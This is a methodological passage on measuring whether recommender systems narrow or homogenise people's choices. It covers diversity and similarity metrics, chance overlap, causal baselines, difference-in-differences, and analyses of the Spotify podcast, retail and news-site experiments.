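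In the example where a recommender moves four users from one separate item each to the same two items, the entropy of each person's own choices rises from 0 bits to 1, while the differences between people fall from 2 bits to 0. Pooled entropy is the sum of the two, so it falls from 2 bits to 1.

Now suppose that four people each split their choices evenly between A and B, and that later two of them choose only A and the other two choose only B. The average entropy of each person's own choices falls from 1 bit to 0, while the part of the entropy that comes from differences between people rises from 0 to 1 bit. The pooled entropy stays at 1 bit because A and B still each get half of all choices, so someone with only the pooled figures would see no change.

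| Choices | Pooled entropy (bits) | Mean individual entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Mean Jaccard | Intragroup diversity | Pooled Gini (4 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AB; AB; AB; AB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A; A; B; B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The divergence also correctly falls, from 1 bit to 0.72, for the ten listeners whose intragroup diversity rose as they converged.

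Converting entropies to effective numbers turns the sum into a product, just as a listener's yearly figure is her weekly figure multiplied by the effective number of distinct weeks. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes the same rule for plots in a forest. For people, the second factor is the effective number of distinct tastes. The four users start with four tastes of one item each (4 = 1 × 4) and end with one taste that covers two items (2 = 2 × 1). A platform's managers may find "the number of distinct tastes fell from four to one" easier to understand than a fall of two bits.

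Anwar and colleagues split diversity in a similar way for items on a single scale, such as films placed from light to serious. Their inter-user diversity is the variance of the users' average positions, and their intra-user diversity is the average variance within each user's choices. If all users make the same number of choices, the two add up to the variance of all the choices pooled together. But because inter-user diversity compares only averages, it counts a viewer who watches both extremes equally as identical to one who watches only the middle, even if they have never seen the same film.

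They then combine the two parts into a filter bubble effect, defined as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, and a homogeneity measure, defined as 1/√(inter² + intra²). Like the pooled figures, the homogeneity measure cannot distinguish four people who each split their choices from two opposed camps. If A is at −1 on the scale and B at +1, moving from the first case to the second raises inter-user diversity from 0 to 1 and lowers intra-user diversity from 1 to 0, so homogeneity stays at 1. The filter bubble ratio is ambiguous too, because it falls both when individuals' choices broaden and when their averages converge. In the paper's simulation, recommenders based on past consumption lowered the ratio almost entirely by making users' averages more alike. Reporting the two parts separately shows which change has occurred.

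The entropy identity also holds when people are weighted unequally, as long as all three terms use the same weights. Sales totals weight each customer by how much they buy. If an analyst subtracts an unweighted average of individual entropies from the pooled entropy of sales totals, the result isn't the divergence and can be negative.

### Concentration of the totals

The Gini coefficient of pooled consumption measures how unequally the group's choices are spread over items. It uses the same formula as the individual version, but with each item's total across the group instead of one person's count. It is popular because it doesn't require individual histories.

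Like the individual version, this coefficient depends on which items are included, so it rises when a shop adds items that nobody buys. Barlacchi and colleagues include every item in a fixed catalogue. Holtz and colleagues include only the 1,000 most popular podcasts in each group, which keeps podcasts that hardly anyone plays from dominating the result but misses any change among less popular podcasts. The coefficient also depends on the number of sales. When most items have only a few sales, fewer will have zero by chance in a busier month, and the coefficient will fall.

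Pooled concentration and similarity between people often rise together. In a simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues using Amazon purchases, the recommenders that concentrated sales the most also made users the most alike. But concentration can rise while similarity stays the same if people who already choose a popular item choose it more often. Suppose four listeners each play one shared hit and one song of their own, ten times each. Later, each plays the hit 19 times and their own song once. The hit's share of all plays has risen from 50% to 95%, but any two listeners still have one song in common out of the three they play between them, so the mean Jaccard index is still 0.33.

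In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation with Last.fm listening data, the top tracks similarly gained plays but almost no new listeners. They detected this by plotting both the number of plays and the number of different listeners for each item. Only the number of listeners affects how many items two people share on average. An item that m people have chosen is shared by m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so summing this over all items and dividing by the number of all pairs of people gives the average number of shared items. A platform that publishes the number of different users for each item therefore reveals much more about convergence than one that publishes only sales.

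Measures of similarity between users and inequality across items can give different results even when nobody chooses an item twice, as in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. They compared matrix factorisation, which learns from patterns in everyone's past choices, with content filtering, which matches items' labels to a user's interests. Users became about equally alike under both, but matrix factorisation left consumption more unequal across items. The Gini coefficient is higher when everyone chooses the same few hits than when people become alike within many small groups that each favour different items.

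### Overlap by chance

People who choose more will overlap more, even if they choose at random. Two people who each draw 10 items at random from a catalogue of 100 will share one item on average, out of about 19 that at least one of them drew, so their Jaccard index will be about 0.05. If they each draw 50, they will share about 25 out of 75, and the index will be about 0.33. In general, if each person draws a fraction f of the catalogue at random, the index will be about f/(2 − f) by chance alone.

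A recommender that only gets people to use a service more can appear to make their choices more alike, because longer histories are more likely to overlap by chance. The same problem arises when histories accumulate over time. Barlacchi and colleagues found that similarity between Amazon users rose over the simulated months at every level of reliance on the recommender. Part of this rise may be chance overlap, since the users kept adding to their histories from a catalogue of only 1,448 items.

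Ecologists face this problem when they compare the sites where two species live. According to *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets*, the standard test for the index assumes that each species occurs at half of all sites, so the index expected for unrelated species is 0.33. For two people with 10 items each out of 100, an index of 0.2 would be well below 0.33 but about four times what chance predicts. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* criticises researchers for assuming that pairs with the same index are equally strongly associated.

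Popular items raise chance overlap further. Suppose each person still has 10 of the 100 items, but half the population has each of ten popular items and everyone fills the rest of their list at random. Two people who have never influenced each other will then have an index of about 0.16.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is misleading in the same direction. Measured entropy is too low for people who have made few choices but nearly correct for a large pool of people's choices, so people with identical tastes appear to differ. As they use the service more, the error shrinks and they seem to converge.

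**Equal-sized samples.** Sampling the same number of choices from each person works here as it does for individual diversity. With samples of ten items, the mean index is 0.05 whether people have 10 random items or 50. The result can be usefully compared only with samples of the same size. Two people with the same fifty items will share only about two in samples of ten, so their sampled index will be about 0.11, although their true index is 1. The uncorrected index is also worth reporting, because people who have tried more things do have more in common. The sampled index indicates whether the system is steering them towards the same things.

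**Comparison at the same activity level.** A researcher can instead compare pairs of people who each have, say, 20 to 30 items, before and after the system arrives. This keeps everyone's full list, but the system may change who falls into that range. If it turns light users into moderate ones, the later pairs will include people with different tastes from those in the earlier pairs.

**Random and shuffled null models.** A null model is an artificial dataset that keeps some features of the real one and randomises the rest. The researcher calculates the mean index in thousands of such datasets and checks how far the real value lies above the results. *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer’s disease classifiers* does this for lists of important gut bacteria in four groups of patients. It averages the Jaccard index over the six pairs of lists, then repeats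 the calculation for 100,000 sets of random lists of the same length. Because some bacteria were rare in some groups, it also reports a version that draws each group's random list only from bacteria common enough in that group. A study comparing film choices across countries would need a similar restriction if some films were unavailable in some countries.

Randomising the data can remove the effect under study if it preserves the wrong features. Researchers often shuffle the data by repeatedly swapping items between people, so that each person keeps the same number of items and each item keeps the same number of people. But the average number of items a pair shares depends only on how many people have each item, so this shuffling cannot change it. If a recommender pushed everyone towards the same ten hits, the shuffled data would contain the same ten hits, and the excess similarity would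 be close to zero. This null model suits tests of whether people resemble their friends or neighbours more than strangers. To detect convergence on hits, the random lists should draw items according to their popularity before the system arrived.

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* provides a significance test for a single pair's Jaccard index. In a study of narrowing, whether a pair's overlap is significant matters less than whether the excess over chance has grown, because two friends' choices may have overlapped far more than chance predicts long before any recommender existed.

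### Uncertainty in a group's figure

A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each person belongs to 999 of them, so one listener with very unusual taste lowers 999 similarity scores at once. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent will be much too small. If the scores of two pairs that share a person have a correlation of just 0.1, the true standard error for a thousand people is about 14 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

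The bootstrap avoids this if it resamples people. The researcher draws a thousand people at random from the original thousand, allowing repeats, and recalculates the group figure from their choices. The researcher repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for the mean Jaccard index, the divergence, intragroup diversity and the pooled Gini coefficient. For the Jaccard index, the calculation has to skip pairs of copies of the same person, because those pairs have an index of 1. With 100 people whose true average is 0.05, including them would raise the average by about a fifth.

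People are the right unit of analysis only if they entered the study independently. Spotify assigns its users to buckets, and everyone in a bucket receives the same treatment and has the same history of earlier experiments. Holtz and colleagues had 852,937 users but only 180 buckets, so they resampled whole buckets, using a cluster bootstrap with 1,000 draws. In a simulation, all users in a run learn from the same recommender, so the independent unit is the run. Chaney and colleagues average over ten runs and Barlacchi and colleagues over five, which gives them ten and five independent units, however many users each run simulates.

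A live platform with a single recommender trained on everyone's choices is like a single run of an experiment. Resampling its users shows how much the measured convergence depends on which people the researcher observed, but not how differently the same people might have converged if a few early choices had led the recommender to promote other items.

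## Choosing the baseline: narrower than what?

Narrowing is a fall in variety relative to what people would otherwise have done, so a study has to define that baseline before it can estimate narrowing.

### The effect on one person

Statisticians write this kind of comparison in terms of potential outcomes, which are the results a person would have under each alternative. If Y is a measure of individual diversity, person i has the value Yᵢ(1) with the system and Yᵢ(0) without it. The system's effect on her is

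τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

and the system has narrowed her behaviour if τᵢ is below zero. During any one period she either uses the system or doesn't, so one of the two values is always missing. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, note that causal inference is for this reason a missing-data problem.

Nobody can fill in the missing value for a single person, but a researcher can estimate the average effect. This is the average of Yᵢ(1) minus the average of Yᵢ(0), and the two averages can be estimated from different people. If a random half of a service's users get the recommender, that half's average entropy estimates what the average would be if all users had it, and the other half's estimates what the average would be if none did.

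The average effect can be zero even if the system has large effects on individuals, because half the users might lose 0.5 bits while the other half gain 0.5. Averaging over the people who use the system shows whether it has narrowed their behaviour, while averaging over everyone shows what would happen if everyone used it. The two averages may be quite different if the system would most affect the people who don't use it.

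Writing Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) assumes that a person's diversity depends only on whether she uses the system herself. But someone who never opens a recommender may still hear about its suggestions from friends who do.

### The effect on a whole population

Convergence has no value for a single person. Let S be the average similarity over all pairs of people, and let z be the list of who has the system and who does not. The effect of giving the system to everyone is

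S(1, 1, …, 1) − S(0, 0, …, 0)

Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, set out the possible outcomes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible list z. For n people, the table has 2ⁿ columns, so a table for 20 people has more than a million. Researchers observe "exactly one column". A platform that has given its recommender to everyone has observed only the all-ones column. *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (2018) concludes that researchers cannot estimate any causal effect from a single column without assuming something about how the columns are related. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) makes the same point about the average effect of treating everyone instead of no one.

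The usual assumption is that people do not affect one another. For individual diversity, this reduces the table to two values per person. Convergence is still harder to study, because the similarity of a pair depends on whether both people have the system. Suppose the average Jaccard index is 0.5 between two users of a recommender and 0.1 between any other two people. If a share a of the population uses it, about a² of all pairs consist of two users, and the average over all pairs is

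0.1 + 0.4a²

At 10% adoption the average is 0.104, at 50% it is 0.2, and at full adoption it is 0.5. Someone who looked at the whole platform during a 10% pilot would see almost no convergence and might expect an increase of about 0.04 at full adoption, when the true increase would be 0.4. Comparing pairs of users with pairs of non-users would give the right answer, but only if the two groups do not influence each other and the recommender behaves the same way once it learns from everyone.

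Comparisons other than full adoption against none can also be useful. Karwa and colleagues distinguish effects that compare two fixed allocations from effects that average over a rule for who gets the treatment. A regulator may want to know what happens if the share of students using a chatbot rises from 60% to 80%. In the example above, the average similarity would rise from 0.244 to 0.356.

### What could stand in for "without the system"

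The zero in Yᵢ(0) can refer to several alternatives, each of which answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No system | What do recommendations of any kind do? |
| Random suggestions | What does the selection of items do, if people see suggestions either way? |
| Most-popular list | What does personalisation do? |
| Chronological order | What does ranking a feed do? |
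| Ideal recommender that knows everyone's tastes | Is behaviour narrower than would be best for people? |
| Previous version | What does this update do? |
| Period before release | Has behaviour changed since the system arrived? |
| People working unaided | Is work done with the system more alike than work people do by themselves? |

People without a recommender still search, read reviews and ask friends, so a study with a no-system baseline needs an account of how they would have chosen. *To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) models this choice. Films and viewers have positions on a scale, and each viewer wants the film closest to her. A viewer searching alone knows her own taste but has to estimate the films' positions from trailers and reviews, so she makes errors. A recommender has the films' exact positions but estimates the viewer's taste with error. Either can use the estimates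 unadjusted or apply shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards the average to allow for error.

Suppose there is an endless supply of films, and that tastes, films and both kinds of error all have a variance of 1. The model then gives these variances for the films that the whole population watches:

| | Impressions at face value | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers search alone | 0.75 | 1.5 |
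| Recommender chooses | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Shrinkage has opposite effects in the two rows. Viewers who take trailers at face value often pick ordinary films that looked unusual, so they end up with films nearer the middle than they wanted. Shrinkage corrects this. A recommender that uses shrinkage treats everyone as closer to the average viewer, so it gives everyone more central films. With these numbers, a recommender broadens viewing without shrinkage and narrows it with shrinkage. The narrowing is a third if people would otherwise have taken trailers at face value (0.5 against 0.75) and two thirds if they would have allowed for error (0.5 against 1.5). Few platforms have any data on which their users would do.

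Random suggestions draw on the whole catalogue, so nearly any useful recommender will look narrow beside them. They are mainly useful for separating the effect of which items are suggested from the effect of showing suggestions at all. A chronological feed also filters, showing only posts from accounts the person follows, and the accounts that post most often take up most of it. If an earlier recommender suggested whom to follow, its influence remains in the feed.

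The previous version is the natural baseline for a company deciding whether to release an update, but it can hide a long decline. If each of ten updates reduces people's effective number of genres by 3%, the total reduction is 26%, even though each update's effect may look harmless or fall within the margin of error.

For writing and ideas, people working unaided are the obvious baseline, because they also repeat one another. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) therefore count only how much more similar a model's outputs are to one another than people's own answers to the same task.

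### One system, opposite verdicts

Netflix's recommender shows how much the baseline matters. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, 2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million American users and about 7,000 titles. They then simulated what people would watch if Netflix filled the same number of slots with random titles, the most popular titles, or the output of matrix factorisation, the approach Netflix used around 2015. They measure concentration with the HHI, whose inverse is the effective number of titles. The table restates their results as differences between the current recommender and each alternative.

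| Baseline | Effective number of titles under the current recommender | Gini coefficient under the current recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | 2.5% lower | 0.7% higher |
| Most popular titles | 42.5% higher | 0.1% higher |
| Matrix factorisation | 37.5% higher | 1.1% lower |

The effective number shows that Netflix's current recommender narrows total viewing slightly compared with recommending random titles, and broadens it a great deal compared with the other two alternatives. The Gini coefficient instead shows a tiny narrowing compared with recommending the most popular titles. None of these comparisons shows whether the recommender narrows viewing relative to no recommendations, because every alternative still recommends titles.

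The results also depend heavily on the model. Zielnicki and colleagues checked it against a five-week randomised experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what happened. This is good evidence that the model is reliable for changes of that size, which were comparable to those in Netflix's routine tests, but replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change. All but one of the researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the other had been a paid contractor.

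Using an ideal recommender as the baseline can also reverse the conclusion. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* simulates users who each choose 20 of 200 items with no recommendations, with ordinary ones, or with "oracle" recommendations based on exactly how much they would enjoy every item. When similar items tend to have similar value to a user, her successive choices are further apart with ordinary recommendations than with none, and furthest apart with the oracle. Ordinary recommendations therefore broaden individual behaviour compared with no recommendations but narrow it compared with the oracle. Users are more alike with ordinary recommendations than under either baseline. The oracle baseline cannot be calculated for a real platform, because nobody knows how much each person would enjoy every item.

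### Why simple comparisons mislead

After choosing a baseline, a researcher needs data that represent it. Comparing users with non-users can mislead, even though both groups are easy to observe, because people choose whether to use a system and those with narrow tastes may adopt it more readily. A music recommender gives a fan of one genre good suggestions from her first day, while someone who listens to a bit of everything may find the suggestions poor and turn them off. Users would then have narrower tastes than non-users even if the system had no effect on them.

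A recommender also shows each item to the people most likely to want it. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to the recommender picking people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Crediting the whole gap to the recommendation would overstate its effect by a factor of about two.

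Comparing the same people before and after they adopt a system avoids that problem, but people's tastes settle with experience. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* gives a small example. A user expects four items to be worth 0 to her, tries one, and finds that it is worth 0.5. She now expects the two items most similar to it to be worth 0.25 and the least similar one to be worth 0.125, so she tries a similar one next. She is also more certain about the similar items. If the first item had been worth −0.5, a sufficiently cautious user would still choose a similar one, because she would know roughly what to expect. In a before-and-after comparison, this narrowing would look like an effect of whatever system she had started using in the meantime. Ageing, a new job or a new baby can also narrow people's behaviour over longer periods.

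The catalogue and the season change too. When listeners play Christmas songs in December, their listening will have lower entropy over genres and overlap more with other listeners' than it did in October. If a film service loses its licence for a large back catalogue in the month it launches a new recommender, viewing will become more concentrated for a reason unrelated to the recommender. Comparing the same month in successive years controls for the season but not for changes in the catalogue.

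Algorithmic confounding is a further difficulty. If an older recommender was running in the "before" period, a before-and-after comparison measures the new system against the old one. The problem also affects public datasets that researchers use to simulate a baseline. Chaney and colleagues point out that the MovieLens film ratings come from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which learns from other users' choices. The ratings therefore don't show how people choose without a recommender's help. Tests on such data also favour recommenders that resemble the one running when people made their choices.

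Switching the system off does not restore the original baseline either. Suppose five years of recommendations have led someone to listen to the same 12 artists. If the service turns off its recommender for a month, she will probably keep playing those 12, and the experiment will find no effect. That result is correct for a month without the recommender, but the effect of five years with it could still be large.

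Once nearly everyone uses a system, there may be no suitable comparison group. For example, the few people who don't use a navigation app are probably unusual drivers, and they drive in traffic that the app has redirected. Pappalardo and colleagues classify studies in which the whole population is subject to a single recommender as observational, and warn that causes are hard to establish from such studies.

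### Four estimates from the same data

Suppose a music service launches an optional recommender. A researcher measures entropy over genres for the same people during equal periods before and after the launch.

| Average entropy (bits) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Non-adopters | 2.4 | 2.3 | −0.1 |

Adopters' entropy with the recommender is 1.8 bits. To calculate the recommender's effect on them, the researcher also needs an estimate of what their entropy would have been without it, and each method produces a different one.

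| Method | Adopters' entropy without the recommender | Estimated effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the groups afterwards | 2.3 | −0.5 | Adopters would have been like non-adopters |
| Compare adopters before and after | 2.0 | −0.2 | Adopters would not have changed |
| Difference-in-differences | 1.9 | −0.1 | Adopters would have changed by as much as non-adopters |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for earlier trends | 1.8 | 0 | Adopters would have gone on falling 0.1 bits faster |

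Converted to effective numbers of genres, the first estimate is a loss of 29%, the second 13%, the third 7% and the last nothing.

The data rule out the first estimate. Adopters were already 0.4 bits below non-adopters before the recommender existed, so it cannot have caused most of the 0.5-bit gap. The second estimate is doubtful because non-adopters also narrowed, which suggests that something else, such as the season or a change in the catalogue, affected both groups.

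Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change: −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1. It allows the groups to start at different levels and removes anything that affects both equally. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the recommender. Nobody can test this directly, because it concerns what adopters would have done, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. Suppose that one period before the table starts, adopters had an entropy of 2.2 bits and non-adopters 2.5. Adopters then fell by 0.2 bits before the launch while non-adopters fell by 0.1, exactly as they did afterwards. If adopters would have kept falling faster by the same amount without the recommender, it had no effect.

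The adjusted estimate isn't necessarily the best one, because it replaces one assumption about trends with another. People may take up a recommender when they notice that their listening has become stale. Without it, they might soon have started exploring on their own. In that case, the recommender narrowed their listening more than any trend line suggests. Researchers can't distinguish a steady trend from a temporary dip with only one earlier period. Five or six would help, and so would asking people why they adopted the recommender when they did.

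The estimate also depends on the scale. Equal falls in bits are equal percentage falls in the effective number of genres, so the group that starts with more genres loses more of them. If adopters had gone from 2.0 to 1.9 bits and non-adopters from 2.4 to 2.3, the estimate in bits would be zero. But adopters would have lost 0.27 effective genres and non-adopters 0.35, so the estimate in effective genres would be that the recommender had slightly broadened adopters' listening. A researcher should choose the scale on which parallel trends are most plausible, and do so before seeing the result.

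The three estimates that use the non-adopters' figures would also change if the recommender had influenced the non-adopters. If half of their 0.1-bit fall came from hearing adopters' playlists, they would have fallen by only 0.05 bits without the recommender. Assuming parallel trends, adopters would then have ended at 1.95 bits without it, and the effect on them would be −0.15 bits instead of −0.1.

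The same arithmetic works for convergence if the researcher replaces average entropy with the average similarity among adopters and among non-adopters. But each group then provides only one figure per period, however many people it contains. With only two groups, a researcher cannot tell how far the two figures would have diverged by chance, so the comparison needs many separate groups, such as schools or cities, that adopted the system at different times or not at all.

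## Randomised experiments on live systems

Difference-in-differences relies on an assumption about how adopters would have changed without the recommender. A platform can avoid that assumption by choosing at random who gets the recommender. The two groups then differ only by chance at the start, so if one later chooses from a narrower range, by more than chance would explain, the recommender caused the difference. The estimate can still be wrong if the recommender affects who is included in the analysis, or if the two groups influence each other.

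### The Spotify podcast experiment

From 18 April to 2 May 2019, Spotify ran the podcast experiment that Holtz and colleagues analysed. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify before. Each had a shelf of ten podcasts, called "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home screen. A neural network chose the treatment group's podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details, while the control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age band and country. Spotify prepared both sets of suggestions beforehand and did not update them. The shelf disappeared once a user streamed or followed any podcast.

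The experiment therefore shows how two kinds of suggestion affect people's first podcasts. No feedback loop could develop, because users' actions didn't change later suggestions. The choice of control also made it likely that personalisation would appear to make people less alike, since in the control group every woman aged 25 to 29 in Denmark, for example, saw the same ten podcasts. Spotify kept some users out of all experiments on the home screen, so they saw no such shelf. Holtz and colleagues left these users out of the analysis, but they could have provided a rough comparison with no recommendations.

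The table shows how the treatment group differed from the control group across the whole app, and separately for streams that began on the home screen and those that began elsewhere.

| | Whole app | Home screen | Rest of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% | +55.75% | +10.47% |
| Users who streamed at least one podcast | +36.33% | +59.17% | +12.55% |
| Average entropy among those users | −11.51% | −17.70% | −3.31% |
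| Intragroup diversity | 0.710 → 0.753 | 0.654 → 0.746 | 0.769 → 0.772 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The Gini coefficient over the 1,000 most popular podcasts also fell, from 0.692 to 0.642, so total listening was spread more evenly.

The differences in the last column are surprising because the experiment changed nothing in those parts of the app. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have affected what people looked for on their own. A simpler possible explanation is that people were continuing with a podcast they had found on the shelf. The shelf vanished after their first stream, so they may have had to find the next episode through search or their library. After the experiment, the differences between the groups shrank quickly or disappeared, but this comparison is uninformative from late May, when Spotify gave everyone the personalised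 shelf.

The entropy figure is based on very little listening per person. According to the consumption tables, control users who streamed anything streamed about 1.6 podcasts each. This average is rough. The consumption tables imply about 48,000 streamers in total, while the entropy table covers about 76,000, probably because the two analyses counted streams differently. With so few podcasts per person, entropy depends heavily on how many category labels each podcast has.

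Average entropy among streamers seems to have been 0.620 nats in the control group and 0.549 in the treatment group. The published table has the opposite sign, but only this reading gives a fall of 11.5%. If everyone had streamed a single podcast with one or two labels, these averages would mean that 89% of control streamers and 79% of treatment streamers had picked a podcast with two labels. In that case, labelling could account for the whole fall. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall comes from labelling. Most podcasts in the catalogue have one label, but that may not be true of the ones people streamed.

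### Counting only the people who streamed

Holtz and colleagues calculated the 11.51% fall among people who streamed at least one podcast, and the personalised shelf increased the number of those people by more than a third. This can produce a fall even if nobody narrows. Suppose the control group has 100 streamers with an average entropy of 0.6. In the treatment group, the same kind of people also stream and also average 0.6, but the recommender attracts another 40 people who would otherwise have streamed nothing. They try one or two podcasts each and average 0.3. The new average is

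(100 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.3) / 140 = 0.514

This is 14% lower, although the 100 haven't changed and the 40 are listening to more than before.

Including everyone in the analysis avoids this problem, and when Holtz and colleagues did so, they found that personalisation raised average entropy by 21.16%. But people who streamed nothing count as zero, so the increase mostly reflects the larger number of people who tried podcasts. It doesn't show whether people who would have streamed anyway chose a wider or narrower range of podcasts.

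Holtz and colleagues isolated those people using principal stratification, which classifies people by what they would do under both treatments. "Always takers" would stream a podcast with either shelf, "compliers" only with the personalised one, and "never takers" with neither. Only always takers have a range that can be compared between the two conditions. Nobody can observe which type a person is, because a streamer in the treatment group might be an always taker or a complier. Holtz and colleagues therefore used each user's age, gender and account age to estimate the probability that the user was of each type, and used these probabilities as weights. They estimate that personalisation lowered always takers' entropy by 0.070 nats (95% confidence interval 0.062 to 0.076).

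This estimate needs two strong assumptions. Monotonicity means that everyone who would stream when shown the popular list would also stream when shown the personalised one. That could easily be false for someone who would try a famous comedy podcast but ignore ten obscure ones. Principal ignorability means that, among treatment-group streamers of the same age, gender and account age, always takers and compliers have the same average entropy. In the example above, the 100 always takers average 0.6 and the 40 compliers average 0.3. If the two groups were similar in age, gender and account age, the method would assign both an average of 0.514. The resulting estimate would be that the always takers had narrowed by 0.086, when they had not narrowed.

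The Spotify estimate has this weakness because age, gender and account age can hardly separate always takers from compliers. They explain less than 2% of the variation in streamers' entropy and less than 1% of the variation in who streamed. The estimate of −0.070 is almost identical to the unadjusted difference of −0.071, but the two would probably be this close whether or not always takers had narrowed. The model passed a check that Holtz and colleagues ran, but the check uses only the same three characteristics.

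A more cautious analysis keeps monotonicity and drops principal ignorability. In the example, the 100 always takers could be any 100 of the 140 streamers. Their average is lowest, at 0.48, if they include all 40 people with an entropy of 0.3, and highest, at 0.6, if they include none of them. The effect on always takers is therefore between −0.12 and zero. Holtz and colleagues don't publish the data for this calculation, but they do publish averages, and about 73% of treatment-group streamers were always takers. For the effect to be zero, compliers would have to average about 0.35 nats and always takers 0.62, which is a large gap but a possible one. For streams that began outside the home screen, compliers would have to average about 0.39 and always takers 0.55. That gap is smaller, so the 3.31% fall there is weaker evidence of narrowing.

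Avoiding this problem is easier than correcting it. If a study enrols only people who were already making at least 20 choices a month, nearly all of them will probably make some choices in either group, and few will enter or leave the analysis because of the treatment. The result will apply only to regular users.

Researchers should also compare the sizes of the groups. Spotify assigned users through buckets, and treatment buckets contained 4,714 users on average, compared with 4,761 in the control group. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Holtz and colleagues attribute it to the neural network randomly failing to produce suggestions for some users. Losing even 1% of a group could matter if the missing users were unusually likely to stream, because only a few per cent of users streamed anything.

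### A shop and a news site

Lee and Hosanagar (2017) report the opposite pattern in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, the manuscript of their 2019 paper. Their experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 users. The control group saw no recommendations. One treatment group saw products that people had bought along with the product on the page, and another saw products that people had viewed along with it. Both recommenders also used the shopper's own history.

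Pooled purchases and views were significantly more concentrated with either recommender than in the control group. The Gini coefficient depends on the number of sales, and the control group was more than six times as large as either treatment group, so Lee and Hosanagar repeatedly drew smaller samples from the control group before comparing it with the others.

The experiment found no clear change in individual diversity, but it had little chance of finding one. Most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, and everyone who buys one item has the same Gini coefficient, whichever item they choose. The coefficient also covered every category on the site. The average coefficients were about 0.998 in all three groups and differed by less than 0.0001.

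Joint purchases are more informative. Lee and Hosanagar drew a network in which two product subcategories are linked if someone bought from both. With purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and it was linked to 61 other subcategories instead of 43. Shoppers seem to have combined more kinds of product, but many of them added the same kinds. Some of the extra links may reflect larger baskets, since buyers bought 2.56 items on average with these recommendations and 2.44 without.

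Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran a much longer experiment on a German news site, for over 20 weeks from December 2017. An editor chose and ordered about 80 articles for the homepage. In treatment sessions, an algorithm filled the fourth position with the article that the reader seemed most likely to click, leaving the top three unchanged. Control sessions kept the editor's order. The site randomised each session separately, so the same reader sometimes saw the algorithm's choice and sometimes the editor's.

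For each reader, Claussen and colleagues calculated the HHI of clicks across news categories, once for treatment sessions and once for control sessions. For clicks on the fourth position, the HHI was 6% higher with the algorithm. The average HHI was about 0.75, so a 6% increase would reduce the effective number of categories from about 1.33 to 1.26. Both numbers are low partly because that position received only 0.027 clicks per session, so many readers' figures must be based on one or two clicks. The trial's registration, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), includes changes in consumption across categories among its questions, but it dates from after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show that they chose this measure in advance.

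The HHI gap between the algorithm and the editor was larger for readers who had visited more often, probably because the algorithm had more data on them and could match their existing interests better. Frequent visitors may also differ from occasional ones in other ways. Claussen and colleagues interpret the larger gap as the algorithm reinforcing people's preferences over time and leading them down a "rabbit hole". But if months of algorithmic suggestions had narrowed a reader's interests, the comparison would have missed much of the change, because she would have brought those narrower interests to her control sessions too.

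The table compares the three experiments.

| | Holtz and colleagues | Lee and Hosanagar | Claussen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group saw | Podcasts popular in their demographic group | No recommendations | An editor's choice |
| Basis of the suggestions | The user's music listening and demographics | What other shoppers bought or viewed, plus the user's history | The reader's clicks, plus current interest among all readers |
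| Updated during the test | No | Every three days | Daily |
| Individual diversity | Lower | No clear change | Lower |
| Pooled diversity | Higher | Lower | Not reported |

The different control groups could explain the conflicting results for pooled diversity. Suppose the Gini coefficient of podcast listening would have been 0.60 without any shelf. Listening would then have been more concentrated with personalised suggestions (0.642) than with no suggestions, but less concentrated than with the popular list (0.692), and the results from Spotify and the shop would be consistent.

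Claussen and colleagues suggest that the type of algorithm explains the different results for individual diversity. In their data, reading narrowed little while suggestions came mainly from other people's clicks, and narrowed more once the algorithm had enough data on the reader. A recommender based on other people's purchases may well introduce shoppers to things they would not have tried. However, the shop's measure could barely have detected a narrowing of the size found on Spotify, so the algorithms' effects may not differ as much as the results suggest. Testing both kinds of algorithm on one site, with the same control group and measure, would settle this.

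### When the groups influence each other

Treated users' choices also affect the control group, as Pappalardo and colleagues warn. For example, treated users may change a bestseller chart that everyone sees. If both groups converge on the same items as a result, the difference between them will be smaller than the recommender's total effect.

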